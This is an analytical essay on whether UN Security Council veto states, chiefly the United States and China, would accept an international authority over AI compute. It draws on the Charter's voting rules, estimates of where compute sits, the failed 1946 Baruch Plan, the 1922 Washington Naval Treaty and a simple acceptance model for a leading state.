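# Would states with a veto accept international control of AI compute?

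## The veto, and what an authority over AI compute would control

Developers train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips, which they install by the hundred thousand in large data centres. This hardware is usually called AI compute, and most of it is in the United States and China. Since about 2023, some researchers have proposed an international authority over it, often comparing it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The proposals range from an office that keeps a list of chips to a body that could switch data centres off.

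All of them face the problem of the veto in the UN Security Council. The United States and China are permanent members, along with France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and each of the five can block the Council's substantive decisions alone. No majority of other countries can oblige the United States or China to open a data centre to anyone. An authority would need their agreement, so much depends on what terms could persuade them to give it.

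### The veto in the Charter

The word "veto" does not appear in the United Nations Charter, the treaty of 1945 that founded the organisation. The power comes from a voting rule in Article 27(3). The Council has fifteen members, and a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". One vote against from a permanent member therefore defeats a text that the other fourteen support. (By long practice, an abstention does not count as a vote against.)

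The clause contains a narrow exception: a party to a dispute must abstain, but only from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional bodies. Under Chapter VI, the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend how to settle it. Its power to impose measures on a state, such as cutting off trade or communications, comes from Chapter VII, where the duty to abstain does not apply. If other governments accused a veto state of hiding a data centre, that state would have to abstain from a vote recommending that it talk to its accusers, but it could veto any sanctions against itself.

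Changing the rule is no easier. Article 108 requires two thirds of the General Assembly's members to vote for an amendment to the Charter, and then two thirds of the member states, including all five with a veto, to ratify it. The five cannot prevent a general conference from meeting under Article 109 to review the Charter, but all five must also ratify any change it recommends. Amendments in 1965 enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, but left the veto unchanged.

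### Three routes to an authority

The Security Council could create an authority by binding resolution. It would first have to determine, under Article 39, that uncontrolled AI compute threatens international peace. It could then decide on measures under Article 41, which Article 25 commits every UN member to carry out. This is the only route that could bind a country against its will. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which is how a government would probably describe its data centres. The only exception is for enforcement under Chapter VII, so compulsory access depends on a vote in which a veto state may use its veto to protect itself. That state can block the resolution at the first vote, or let it pass once the text exempts that state.

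A treaty on AI compute would not need the Security Council's approval. No state can veto other countries' decision to sign one, and no state has to join. A veto state can block the treaty only in its own territory, by staying out, unless the drafters give it more power. The UN Charter, for example, took effect only after all five veto states and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. If a compute treaty had a similar clause, any state named in that clause could stop the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

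The third possibility is a body set up by the General Assembly, which may create subsidiary organs under Article 22. The Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority, so the five could all vote against the body and lose. The Assembly could also make them share the cost, because Article 17 lets it apportion the organisation's expenses among the members. But it cannot give the new body power over them. On matters of peace and security the Assembly makes recommendations, and under Article 11(2) it must refer any question that requires action to the Council. An Assembly body could publish reports and invite governments to declare their chips, but a veto state would defeat it by ignoring the invitation. Giving the Assembly stronger powers would again require a Charter amendment under Article 108.

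A country has a practical veto if it can defeat a scheme by staying out of it, whatever the voting rules say and even if it has no seat on the Council. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that chip factories use to print the finest circuits. American export controls against China already cover these machines, according to Ansari's survey of the technical options, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If Taiwan, which has no seat in the UN, declined to count the chips leaving its factories, or the Netherlands, which has no permanent seat on the Council, declined to say where the machines went, any world register of AI hardware would be incomplete.

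### Why the proposals settle on compute

Data, algorithms and trained models matter as much to AI as chips do, but people can copy them very easily. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard argument for controlling them: outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, suppliers can withhold them, inspectors can measure them, and very few companies make them. A brief by independent scientists, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, adds that frontier developers cannot do without them. The computing used to train frontier systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

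Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, gives an idea of the physical scale. In February 2025, the site had no AI computing capacity, and builders were only starting to clear land next to an existing building. By June 2026, it had 946 megawatts of power for its computers and had cost about $35.8 billion, according to *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimates that the site has as much computing power as 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. It based these estimates on satellite and drone pictures, the visible cooling equipment and company disclosures, so it didn't need permission to enter the site.

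The supply chain for AI chips is narrower than the one for nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item under nuclear export controls, but one to three companies at many steps of AI chip production. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

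This case has weaknesses. The 86 sites listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* account for an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute, so more than half lies elsewhere, and sites drawing under 100 megawatts are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Developers also keep making models more efficient. Stanford HAI reports that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Belfield concedes that his scheme would lose much of its point if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

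Time is a further difficulty. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chips with built-in features to meter or limit their use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari expects chip production to become less concentrated over roughly the same period, which would make such features harder to impose. An agreement about the very largest campuses could begin with satellite pictures and power bills, but those would not be enough to start one that promised to account for every chip.

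### Five levels of power

"Control of compute" can mean anything from paperwork to confiscation. The proposals sort into five levels.

| Level | What the authority could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Keep a record of who holds the chips | An international registry of AI chips, one of the options in Sastry and colleagues |
| Inspect | Check the record on site | Auditors who compare a data centre's chips with its usage reports, as Belfield proposes |
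| License | Refuse permission before training starts | Cloud companies that rent large-scale compute only to registered developers, a model in the UN Scientific Advisory Board brief |
| Own and operate | Hold the machines itself | A neutral data centre that several states build and guard together, adapted from the same brief |
| Shut down | Stop machines that are already running | A "Global Compute Pause Button", with chips that halt at a preset number of operations, which Ansari describes |

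Sastry and colleagues offer their mechanisms as options and disagree among themselves about which, if any, are desirable. A higher level also does not always require a state to give up more control. Members would give up little to an authority that ran one joint research centre and had no right to enter any other building, but nearly all their control to one that owned every large facility, as the United States proposed for nuclear energy in 1946.

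Licensing needs a rule about who must apply. The usual suggestion is a FLOP threshold, set by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one system. The European Union's AI Act already uses one for a milder purpose, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly when training compute doubles twice a year. It may cover a handful of companies when diplomats agree on it and dozens by the time parliaments ratify it, unless somebody has the power to raise it. A veto state will want to know who would hold that power.

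The powers an authority would have also limit how it could be set up. The General Assembly could open a voluntary register without the consent of any veto state. A right to inspect data centres on a veto state's soil, or to license what happens in them, requires that state to sign a treaty or let a Security Council resolution pass. Whether a government could refuse a shutdown depends on how the shutdown is carried out. A government that has to carry out the authority's order can still refuse when the order arrives, but it gives up that choice in advance if it installs chips that stop by themselves.

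### Who has the compute

The newest estimates, from Epoch AI, are based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. They put 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

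Other methods give China a somewhat larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of known clusters and put the United States at 75 per cent and China at 15 per cent. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reported two independent estimates for China, both near 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is about 16 per cent of Stanford's world total of 17.1 million, but it includes chips in other countries that Chinese users access remotely, and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. For the other three veto states, the figures are only upper limits, derived from a chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) that relies partly on older Epoch data.

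| Veto state | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| United States | 72% of supply since 2022; 78% in the first half of 2026 |
| China | About 10% of supply since 2022; up to about 16% by other methods |
| France | Under 5%, the figure for the whole European Union |
| United Kingdom | Some part of the 5% that all remaining countries share |
| Russia | Some part of the same 5% |

The largest single sites are American as well. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle led with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of these estimates is likely to be off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain,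 but the American lead over China is well outside that margin. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China is building bigger sites. The Galaxy campus, also in Inner Mongolia, had 120 megawatts built by the autumn of 2026 and is planned to reach 800 by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

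Because hardware is so unevenly spread, the same rules would affect the five states very differently. An authority that licensed large training runs would put the core of a leading American industry partly under foreign control. China would submit a much smaller stock of machines to the same rules, but a cap on growth could keep it in second place, at a disadvantage of roughly seven to one. France, Russia and the United Kingdom have little hardware to inspect and would gain a say over other countries' machines. Their vetoes matter if the Council has to approve the authority, but a treaty without any of the three could still cover more than four fifths of the world's AI compute. Belfield suggests access to advanced chips as an inducement to join, but this would matter most to countries that import the chips and least to the United States, whose companies design them.

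## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

Great powers have formally negotiated only once over an international authority that would own a strategic technology. From June 1946, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries discussed whether to hand atomic energy over to such an authority in talks at the UN. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs, the Soviet Union was working hard to build its own, and each had a veto in the Security Council. The talks failed, and there is only weak evidence for the common explanation that the Soviet veto was the cause.

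The UN Atomic Energy Commission came out of a trade between the United States and the Soviet Union. In Moscow in December 1945, American diplomats asked for a commission that would work "by separate stages", because they did not want to release weapons information before controls existed. Soviet diplomats wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council, where their country had a veto. Each side got what it asked for, as Wu recounted in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US House of Representatives. The General Assembly set up the commission on those terms in January 1946. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Council, plus Canada.

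### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The American position began with a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape the board's thinking. Their report came out in March 1946.

The consultants first rejected the simplest scheme, leaving atomic plants in national hands and sending inspectors. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and every plant able to produce bomb material. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be in violation, whatever the purpose. Governments and companies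 could still do research and generate electricity under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants believed would be useless for weapons. They were wrong, because no such denaturing is technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe noted in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of these years written with AI in mind.

The authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country could seize them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among states in a "strategic balance", so that no government would be far ahead of the others if the authority or the UN broke down. They also estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to respond, if necessary by conventional war.

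The plan was thus a warning system, as Lilienthal admitted. The consultants included no penalties and took no position on the veto because they thought a technical panel should not settle either question.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a report that others had written, and he obtained the right to change it. He gave his speech on 14 June 1946, and Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces it.

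Baruch's largest addition was punishment. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work, and demanded penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. He argued that time would be short, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

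The US administration had itself insisted on a veto when the UN Charter was drafted, because it would not let other countries order American forces into action. Baruch now asked for an exception, confined to atomic energy. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed his proposed sanctions, but Truman approved both the sanctions and the exception. The American delegation argued that the exception left the Charter intact because states would accept it freely by signing a treaty.

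Baruch also weakened the authority's ownership of mines. The authority would have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, but the exact form of control would depend on local conditions, and private or national operators could keep running the mines. Mining companies had lobbied for this, and one of Baruch's advisers was a mining engineer who thought international ownership was unworkable.

Baruch wanted the international authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. This demand later drew the sharpest criticism, but Wu shows that the consultants had already made such a survey a necessary first step. The survey was meant to cover every country, but the Soviet Union stood to lose the most from it because the Americans knew very little about Soviet deposits.

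In return, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, once an adequate system of control was working. Baruch gave no date for this.

### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months under which they would punish violations themselves, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy.

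International control would come afterwards. Gromyko proposed one committee on the exchange of scientific information and another to study how to make states comply. The Security Council would oversee both, with the veto in place. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who thought this amounted to a few principles and "no plan at all".

Gromyko also rejected most of the consultants' plan. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said inspection was incompatible with sovereignty. The Soviet delegation later accepted periodic visits to plants that a government had declared, but it refused to have inspectors stationed permanently in any country and proposed almost nothing to deal with hidden plants.

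Moscow made one real concession in 1946, when it accepted inspection in principle. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, complained in October that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Foreign Minister Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved the wording. It did not settle what inspectors could see or who could stop them.

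### The vote and the end of the talks

On 20 December the Commission approved the American plan in principle, and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion in protest, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946). In the final vote on the Commission's report on 30 December, ten countries voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

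Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council and say that observers took the abstentions as an effective veto. The vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported it in a cable home the same evening, and the Wilson Center account agrees. The Council also had only eleven members in 1946, too few for twelve votes and abstentions. The mistake matters here because no country had a veto in the Commission. The Commission sent its report to the Council on 31 December, and the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows it on the agenda for 14 February. By the end of 1946, the Soviet Union had used its veto in the Council several times, but not yet on the atomic plan.

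The Council debated the report without agreement and sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission adopted a second report in September, with ten countries in favour, the Soviet Union against and Poland abstaining. The Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, decided not to consider it. In May 1948 the Commission adopted a third report, admitting that it had reached an impasse and asking to suspend its work.

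The Soviet Union cast its formal veto only that summer, after the negotiators had already given up, blocking a resolution that approved all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly agreed to suspend the talks.

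### Why a veto on punishment mattered so little

The prospect of a veto could have wrecked the talks long before anyone used it, so the timing does not settle the question. A press account of 30 December 1946, preserved in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, described the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. Gromyko's speech that day contradicts this. According to the Australian Delegation, United Nations, he had three main objections to the report: it did not place the control system within the Security Council, its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. Even if Baruch had given way on the first two, the third would still have required the United States to disarm before any controls existed.

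The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked Baruch's position within a week of the speech. Acheson and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace shared his criticism. As Zaidi and Dafoe set out the argument, if the Soviet Union seized the authority's plants and began making bombs, cooperation in the UN would collapse and the other governments would have to decide whether to go to war. A Soviet veto could not stop them, and removing the veto would not make the decision any easier. Wallace concluded that once states had ratified the treaty, the question of the veto became "meaningless", because the other parties could take whatever action they chose.

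Baruch's worry about time does not justify abolishing the veto, because governments could act on their own sooner than the Council could vote. A memorandum from his own delegation pointed to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, and proposed that the treaty might count some preparations for an atomic attack as an "armed attack". A state acting in self-defence does not need the Council's permission. Abolishing the veto would have given sanctions wider legal force, since Council decisions bind all UN members. That might have helped against a smaller country protected by one of the five permanent members, but against the Soviet Union itself it would have added little beyond the threat of war.

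The proposal still did harm. The historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Wu follows on this point, thought Moscow took it as an attack on the postwar settlement, which rested on agreement among the great powers. It also let Soviet diplomats oppose the plan by defending the UN Charter, though their deeper objections were to ownership and inspection. Baruch had told the American public so often that his position on the veto was vital that he could hardly trade it away.

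The Soviet Union did have a reason to care about voting, because it was heavily outnumbered in the UN and the authority would take many decisions that did not involve punishment, such as where to build plants and whom to license. Skobel'tsyn expected any such body to be American in practice. The Commission's first report would have removed the veto from these decisions too. It stated that the great powers' rule of unanimity should have "no relation to the work" of the control agency, as quoted in a paper held by the National Library of New Zealand.

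On these everyday decisions, Moscow showed some flexibility. In 1947 it proposed that the control body should take decisions on inspection by majority vote "in appropriate cases", a vague phrase that the Americans could have asked it to clarify. Wu suggests that Baruch may have missed this opportunity through stubbornness, but Baruch had left his post on 4 January 1947, according to the note printed with Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. His successors therefore share the blame if the Americans missed a chance. Gromyko also shifted his position on the principle of punishment. He told the Council on 14 February 1947 that violators "should not be left unpunished", according to a United Nations record of the debate, but he continued to insist on the veto.

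### Who had to give something up first

Wallace made a more damaging criticism about staging, the order in which the parties to an agreement give things up. He wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of Soviet progress in atomic science and of Soviet uranium and thorium. The United States held bombs, the factories that made them, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Baruch was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, and Washington would then decide whether to continue.

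The letter became public in September. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Secretary of State Byrnes demanded that Truman choose between Wallace's policy and Byrnes's, and Truman made Wallace resign. Wallace and Baruch argued about the facts of the plan but did not agree.

The plan's terms largely support Wallace. The survey would come early and show the Americans where Soviet uranium lay. Inspectors travelling through the country might also learn where a preventive attack would do most damage. The United States would still have its bombs at that point and could go on making more. If it then left the scheme, it would lose almost nothing and keep what it had learned. The Soviet Union could also leave, but it could not take the information back. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The phrase is apt because a state that can stop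 an agreement after the other side has made its concessions, and before it must make its own, does not need a veto in a council.

American officials designed the stages to give this kind of protection. Acheson thought there should be no second phase if the first revealed bad faith. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand if somebody double-crossed them. The consultants feared that spelling out the stages would make the plan look distrustful and American-made, and they added a section on them only because they expected someone else to write it if they refused. There they assured readers that all operating plants would be in the United States during the transition, which would leave the country ahead if the scheme broke down.

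Two further provisions strengthened the American position. The Commission's report let the Commission decide when each stage ended and the next began, and Washington could count on a majority there. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress could therefore have held up an important part of the bargain even if the president had wanted to go ahead.

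Gromyko's plan, like the Baruch Plan, left the government proposing it free to back out after the other had made the larger sacrifice. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months, and the Soviet Union could then decline to sign a second agreement on control. Soviet negotiators acknowledged that nobody could guarantee such an agreement.

Two proposals could have eased the dispute over timing. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let the parties start a new stage before completing the previous one. The Soviet Union later offered to let the ban on weapons and the system of control take effect at the same time, according to the paper in the National Library of New Zealand. But the two sides still disagreed about ownership and inspection, so the Soviet offer would have solved only part of the problem.

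### Whether fairer terms would have worked

Better stages might have made the offer fairer but still not acceptable to Stalin. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that he did not greatly fear an atomic arms race, expected to catch up, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. He would probably have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to the Soviet state. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

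This evidence is strong but has limits. Gromyko was recalling Stalin's views decades after Stalin's death, and he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The refusal may therefore have depended partly on what Stalin expected from the Americans. Cables in the Wilson Center collection show that Stalin followed the talks closely and approved changes in the Soviet position. They also fit a simpler explanation, that he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly while his scientists worked on a bomb. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and nobody offered Stalin a deal that required both sides to give something up at the same time.

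American support was weak as well. The army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe, and officials increasingly relied on the bomb to offset the imbalance. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of the year the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one with substantial concessions. Even Oppenheimer gave up, and in 1947 he asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

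Much depended on how long Americans expected their monopoly to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A 1946 planning paper, published by the Office of the Historian, urged the government to act before others had bombs, because its lead would shrink. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, though it tested one four years after Hiroshima. Truman believed Groves, so he had little reason to make concessions for an agreement right away.

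American planners also gave little thought to what Moscow might want in exchange. Wu found that they concentrated on making a control system work and on punishing violations, and rarely asked whether the Soviet Union could accept it. She mentions one possible trade, in which the United States would have recognized a Soviet sphere of influence in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors. The trade would have terribly harmed Eastern Europeans, and Stalin might have refused it anyway. But it would at least have addressed the Soviet fear of invasion, which technical detail about mines and reactors could not do.

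Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, which fits the evidence better than any explanation based on the veto alone. The Soviet Union refused an offer that favoured the United States, made by a US government that had little desire to see it succeed. Its refusal therefore doesn't show how a state with a veto would respond to a balanced offer on AI compute.

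### How AI differs

AI also differs from the nuclear technology of 1946 in ways that affect what a government could offer. Of the many differences Zaidi and Dafoe list, the most important here are AI's private ownership, its wide commercial use and the lack of an obvious point at which more capability stops mattering.

Governments built and paid for the first atomic plants, so Baruch could offer American facilities to an international body without first buying them. Private companies did have an interest in mining, and they helped to defeat international ownership before the negotiations opened. AI compute is more like the mines, because five American companies hold most of the world's supply. To transfer their data centres to an international authority, a president would have to compensate the companies or override them. Congress was willing to override private enterprise in 1946, when it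 put fissionable material under government ownership, but there was no large atomic industry then to resist.

Commercial use makes it harder to decide what the authority should own. In the 1940s the economic value of atomic energy was still mostly hypothetical and few plants existed, so the consultants could propose treating any large plant outside the authority's control as a violation. The same rule for AI would outlaw much of an existing industry, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train powerful systems and to serve ordinary customers. An authority would need a boundary between dangerous and harmless computing, and a fixed FLOP threshold would soon be out of date. Baruch foresaw this difficulty for atomic energy and asked for "constant re-examination" of the boundary. The consultants had relied on denatured fuel to separate safe activities from dangerous ones, but they were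 mistaken about the physics.

The third difference affects how much a government loses by stopping. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, additional warheads add much less to its security. A country that starts late can still reach that level, after which neither it nor the leader gains much by building more. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no comparable plateau for AI in 2021. Nobody had clearly established the nuclear plateau in 1946 either, so the lack of one for AI cannot explain why AI would be harder to control than atomic energy was then. It does make the later nuclear agreements a less encouraging precedent, because both superpowers had large arsenals when they signed them. If more compute keeps bringing military or economic advantage, a freeze at today's levels would leave China at a lasting disadvantage, and the United States would give up the chance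 to widen a lead that might still be growing in value.

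## When a leading state gains by accepting limits

A government considering a cap on AI compute has to compare it with the race that would otherwise continue. Under a cap, the leader would give up a probable win and the follower a chance to catch up. A state with a veto can block any agreement it thinks is worse than racing, so whether it accepts a cap depends on its own assessment of the race.

### An acceptance rule

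A simple rule illustrates the choice. Suppose a government accepts a deal if

**D ≥ (1 − r)[pW + (1 − p)L] + rC**

D is the value of the deal to that government, p is its chance of winning the race, and W and L are the values of winning and losing. The race has a chance r of ending in a catastrophe that ruins winner and loser alike, an outcome with value C. The expression in square brackets is the average value of a race that ends without catastrophe.

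Suppose the deal (D) is worth 70, winning the race (W) 100, losing it (L) 20 and a catastrophe (C) 0. If there is no risk of catastrophe, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning values the race at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. That is more than 70, so the leader refuses the deal until the risk of catastrophe (r) reaches about 17 per cent, which lowers the value of the race to 70. A follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning values the race at only 36 even when r is zero, so it accepts the deal at any level of risk.

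The table adds two other chances of winning, and a second case in which the government counts catastrophe as far worse than defeat.

| Chance of winning | Value of a race without catastrophe | Accepts once r reaches (C = 0) | Accepts once r reaches (C = −100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 84 | 17% | 8% |
| 95% | 96 | 27% | 13% |

Two leaders with the same lead and the same estimate of the danger can therefore reach opposite decisions. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At 10 per cent, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning refuses if C is 0 and accepts if C is −100.

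The deal may also be worth more to one side than to the other. With no risk of catastrophe, the leader in the example needs a deal worth 84 and the follower needs one worth 36. Together they need 120, and the deal is worth 140 in total. If negotiators could shift value between the two sides, terms worth 90 to the leader and 50 to the follower would satisfy both. The Soviet Union was behind when it refused in 1946, but Stalin expected to catch up and saw inspectors as a threat, so his p was higher and his D lower than the follower's in this example.

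The rule leaves out cheating, because D assumes that everyone complies. If the leader sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will cheat and win, the deal's value falls from 70 to 55, and the leader refuses the deal until the risk of catastrophe reaches about 35 per cent. The rule also leaves out third states. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without making others stop, the next country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. Finally, the rule treats a state as one person with one set of aims, but a president may care more about the next election than about the country's average prospects, and a ruling party may care more about staying in power.

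### Battleships in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the clearest case of a state proposing limits on a race it was best placed to win. In 1921 Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had the money and shipyards to overtake it. The American building programme of 1916 provided for sixteen new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that admirals expected to decide any war at sea. In November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships, half of them unfinished. He then named the ships that Britain and Japan should scrap in return.

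Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922. It limited their total tonnage of capital ships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. The signatories also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building new capital ships for ten years.

The United States had a large advantage in shipyards, but Hughes probably could not have used it to build more ships, because Congress did not want to pay for them and Senator William Borah had led a popular campaign for naval cuts. The country was therefore less likely to win a naval race than its industry suggested, and the treaty offered it equality with Britain at no cost. Britain was deep in debt. Japan was spending a large share of its budget on its navy and could not have kept up with a determined American building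 programme.

Japan's delegates asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. American codebreakers had read their cables and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan could still hope to hold off a larger American fleet with a smaller one close to home.

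The limits on capital ships held for more than a decade, but competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, dealt with much of that problem. Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. After Japan seized Manchuria and its politics turned against the settlement, the government gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which lapsed two years later. The terms had been better for Japan than an arms race in 1922, but by then they no longer were.

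Hughes's main reason for making the offer, that Congress was reluctant to fund construction, is weak in the case of AI. Private companies pay for most American data centres, so a reluctant Congress would not stop them from being built. Construction might stop if investors lost confidence in the returns, and a president who expected that would have more reason to trade the American lead for concessions while it lasted.

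### Fear after the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union fewer than 4,000. The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba still brought both close to war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or more (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). That is about twice the risk at which the leader in the example gives in, and Kennedy would almost certainly have valued a nuclear war below zero.

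The United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, American officials had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The hotline did not limit any weapons or give either side an advantage. In August the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

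The crisis was only one cause of the test ban. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and radioactive fallout from tests had alarmed the public in many countries. The treaty also required little sacrifice from the leader, because both superpowers could go on testing underground, and they did so for decades. A ban on all tests had failed because they disagreed about how many inspections it would take to catch secret underground tests. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

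Fear thus led the two governments to quickly accept limits that required them to give up little, but more demanding limits still failed. A frightening AI accident might similarly lead governments to set up a hotline or ban one dangerous practice long before anyone capped compute.

### Doubt about the rival

A government can want a deal out of fear and still not trust the other side to keep it. According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, rivals have signed about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Vaynman argues that rivals become more likely to sign when they grow less sure of each other, and that political upheaval inside a country is an important source of this uncertainty.

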